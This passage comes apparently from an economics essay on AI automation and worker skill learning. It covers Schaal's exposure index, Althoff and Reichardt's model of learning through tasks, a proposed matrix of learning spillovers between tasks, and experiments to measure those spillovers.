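Schaal's index is based on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find easy, such as walking through a cluttered room, are often hard for machines, and vice versa. Evolution had a long time to improve movement and very little to improve algebra, so people have similar ability to move but differ greatly at algebra. The index aims to measure which tasks machines can take over in principle, so it should become outdated more slowly than ratings tied to a 2023 chatbot. Management, science and engineering jobs score as the most exposed, and maintenance, farming and construction jobs as the least. The index's scores have a 0.72 correlation with those of Eloundou and colleagues, although the two address different questions.

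Tacit knowledge rises with wages and tends to be lower where the other three properties are higher. Schaal connects this with evidence that AI favors senior workers, who have had time to acquire such knowledge.

But the score measures how much tacit knowledge a task requires, and spillovers depend on where the worker learned it. Suppose the contracts assistant's inspections get a high tacit score and drafting gets a low one. The index would correctly rate drafting as easier to automate. It would also treat inspections as safe because a machine can't easily acquire the assistant's judgment, even though the assistant may have acquired that judgment by drafting. A forklift driver's feel for the clutch might get the same tacit score as the inspections, but automating another of the driver's tasks would not harm it.

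Scoring five tasks on a property like tacit knowledge gives five numbers, but there are twenty possible spillovers between the tasks, one from each task to each of the others. Averaging the five scores can't recover those twenty values. Schaal's scores could still help researchers choose which spillovers to measure. If people can learn a task from a manual, it matters little that they no longer learn it at work, so the spillovers worth measuring are those that help people learn tasks with a lot of tacit knowledge.

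### A model in which workers learn

*Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) comes closest to what the critics ask for. It includes task exposure in a model of the whole labor market in which workers build skills through the tasks they perform, and it estimates that model from real careers.

Workers have five kinds of skill: manual, math, social, technical and verbal. Language models rated how much of each skill every O\*NET task requires. Althoff and Reichardt took career data from a survey that has followed a group of Americans since 1979. It tested their abilities when they were young and recorded their jobs and wages up to 2022. People whose earlier jobs demanded more of a skill should earn more later in jobs that use it, and the size of that effect shows how fast they learn.

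For each skill, next year's level $h'$ depends on this year's level $h$ as follows:

$$h' = (1-\delta)\,h + \sum_{i \in N} \ell_i\, g_i\, e^{-\lambda g_i}, \qquad g_i = \max(r_i - h,\ 0)$$

Here $r_i$ is how much of the skill task $i$ requires, $\ell_i$ is the share of time the worker spends on it, and $N$ is the set of tasks that people still do. The gap $g_i$ is zero for a task the worker has already mastered, so that task teaches nothing. As the gap grows, the worker learns more up to a point, then less because the task is too hard. The parameter $\lambda$ sets that point, and $\delta$ is the rate at which skills fade.

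In the model, AI augments some tasks, so that people do them faster, and automates others. It also simplifies tasks, which lowers the skill they require. Althoff and Reichardt asked language models to predict all three effects for each task, with questions modeled on the 2023 study. In their middle scenario, average wages rise by 28% in the long run and the ratio of high wages (the 90th percentile) to low wages (the 10th) falls by 24%. Simplification causes the fall in inequality, because it opens skilled jobs to people who couldn't do them before.

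Separately, augmentation raises average wages by 22%, automation raises them by 8%, and simplification lowers them by 3%. Simplifying a task makes people more productive at it, so the 3% loss comes from slower learning. Easier tasks leave workers a smaller skill gap to learn from, so average skill falls, most in verbal and technical skills. In this estimate, lost learning reduces the gains from AI but does not come close to canceling them.

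The 28% average gain depends on assumptions outside the learning equation. One is the saving from automation, for which Althoff and Reichardt use Acemoglu's figure of 27%. When they add the cost of adopting AI, estimated from current patterns of use, the average gain shrinks to 0.3%, but inequality still falls by 15%.

In this model, workers learn nothing from an automated task, because the learning equation sums only over the tasks in $N$. But they spend the freed time on the remaining tasks, so they learn more overall if those tasks are, on average, more instructive than the automated one. Suppose a newcomer divides the week evenly among three tasks that would raise a skill by 3, 1 and 1 points a year if done full time. The newcomer gains about 1.7 points a year. If AI automates the most instructive task, the gain falls to 1 point, and if it automates either of the others, the gain rises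 to 2. The model therefore allows for both Bainbridge's worry and the hope that AI will free juniors for better work.

It also includes general learning spillovers. Drafting contracts raises the assistant's verbal skill, which helps with every other task that requires it. But writing the firm's newsletter, if equally demanding, would help with the inspections as much as drafting contracts does, because it would raise the same skill. The five skills don't include specific knowledge, such as what a liability clause looks like. Research on transfer found that practice helps mostly with similar tasks, so using only five skills probably spreads the benefits of practice too widely and misses the strongest links.

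Two other features of the model make its estimate of lost learning look too low, and one makes it look too high. The model's estimated rate of skill loss, $\delta$, is 0.0003 a year, so an unused skill declines by about 0.3% in a decade. That may be right for reading or arithmetic, but pilots' memory for procedures got worse within four months. Experienced workers in the model therefore lose little when AI takes over a task, and nearly all the loss falls on people who have yet to learn it.

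Firms in the model decide how workers spend their time without considering learning, and they automate every task they can. Workers can respond only by choosing a different occupation. Unlike Trammell's programmer, nobody keeps a task for practice. This has the opposite effect, because more learning is lost in the model than in an economy where people protect their skills. Finally, the model leaves out AI mistakes that a practiced worker would catch. Workers whose skills have fallen behind a task's requirements are only slower, by about 4% for one step on O\*NET's seven-step scale.

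### A matrix of spillovers

A direct correction would need to know, for each pair of tasks, how much worse people get at one when they stop doing the other. Let $s_{ij}$ be the fraction of productivity at task $j$ that a worker loses when a machine takes over task $i$, and $t_j$ the share of the week that task $j$ takes now. If AI does the tasks in set $A$ and the losses add up, the remaining work takes

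$$T = \sum_{j \notin A} \frac{t_j}{1 - \sum_{i \in A} s_{ij}}$$

Suppose an AI system takes over drafting and searching for the assistant who spends 40% of the week on inspections, 25% on visitors, 20% on checking, 10% on drafting and 5% on searching. The usual sum gives a saving of 15%. Now suppose, with invented numbers, that losing the drafting lowers productivity by 10% at checking and 5% at inspections, that losing the searching lowers it by 2% at checking, and that there are no other effects. Checking now takes $20/0.88 = 22.7\%$ of the old week and inspections take $40/0.95 = 42.1\%$. With the visitors, the total is 89.8%, so the saving is about 10%. Inspections have an exposure score of zero, but their 5% productivity loss adds 2.1 points, almost as much as the 2.7 points added by the larger loss at checking, because inspections take up twice as much of the week.

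Nobody has such a matrix, and a full one would be very large. O\*NET lists 18,796 tasks across 923 occupations, about twenty per occupation. That makes at least 360,000 directed pairs within occupations, not counting pairs that span occupations, such as a clerk's task and a purchasing manager's. Most entries are probably near zero, and similarity between tasks would be a sensible first basis for guessing which ones aren't.

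Language models could draft the entries, as they did for exposure. In a check by Althoff and Reichardt, the models' skill ratings for 200 combinations of skill and task in an economist's job correlated at 0.70 with the average of two human experts' ratings, which is mildly encouraging. But it is easier to judge what a task requires than what someone would learn from doing it for two years. Without some measured entries for comparison, researchers could not tell whether a plausible draft was accurate.

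### Taking one task away

Measured entries in the matrix have to come from experiments that remove one task and then test the others. The supermarket study in *Automation Enables Specialization* did this, since a kiosk took over payments and the researchers timed the cashiers' scanning. The cashiers scanned faster, which would be a negative entry in the matrix if learning were the cause, but it wasn't. Cashiers who don't take payments are fresher, which can hide a loss of skill, so a better experiment has to separate the effect of fatigue from the effect of learning.

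An employer could measure learning spillovers by randomly choosing some contracts assistants to stop drafting for six months, while keeping their hours on every other task constant. Both those assistants and the ones who kept drafting would then inspect the same set of staged deliveries on the same morning, without AI. Any difference in their results would come from what they had learned or forgotten. The employer would need to analyze newcomers and experienced staff separately, since the same task can teach one group a lot and the other nothing.

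Taking one task away from a group of workers fills a whole row of the matrix, because the employer can test them on all the other tasks at once. The number of people needed is a bigger obstacle. If workers' speeds typically differ from the average by 20%, an employer needs about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5% slowdown. Removing each of an occupation's twenty tasks in turn would then take more than 5,000 people, including the comparison group. An employer with a few hundred contracts assistants could manage one row, and the obvious task to remove is the one it is about to automate. Testing people before the change as well would reduce the number needed, because much of the variation between workers already exists by then.

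Companies already run something close to these experiments when they introduce AI in stages, as the support company did. Outages of its AI system also served as tests of what agents could do without it. A firm could schedule such tests by switching the system off for a randomly chosen team one morning a month and recording speed and errors on every task, including those the AI never touched. The team might get less done that morning, but the practice would make up for some of the loss.

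The entries for effects that appear slowly are the hardest to fill. Six months without drafting may show what happens to a skilled assistant's inspections in the short term, but a ten-year experiment on newcomers would measure the effects of a generation of AI that no longer exists. An entry may also stop mattering before anyone has measured it. The loss from drafting to inspections belongs in the sum only until a machine takes over the inspections too.
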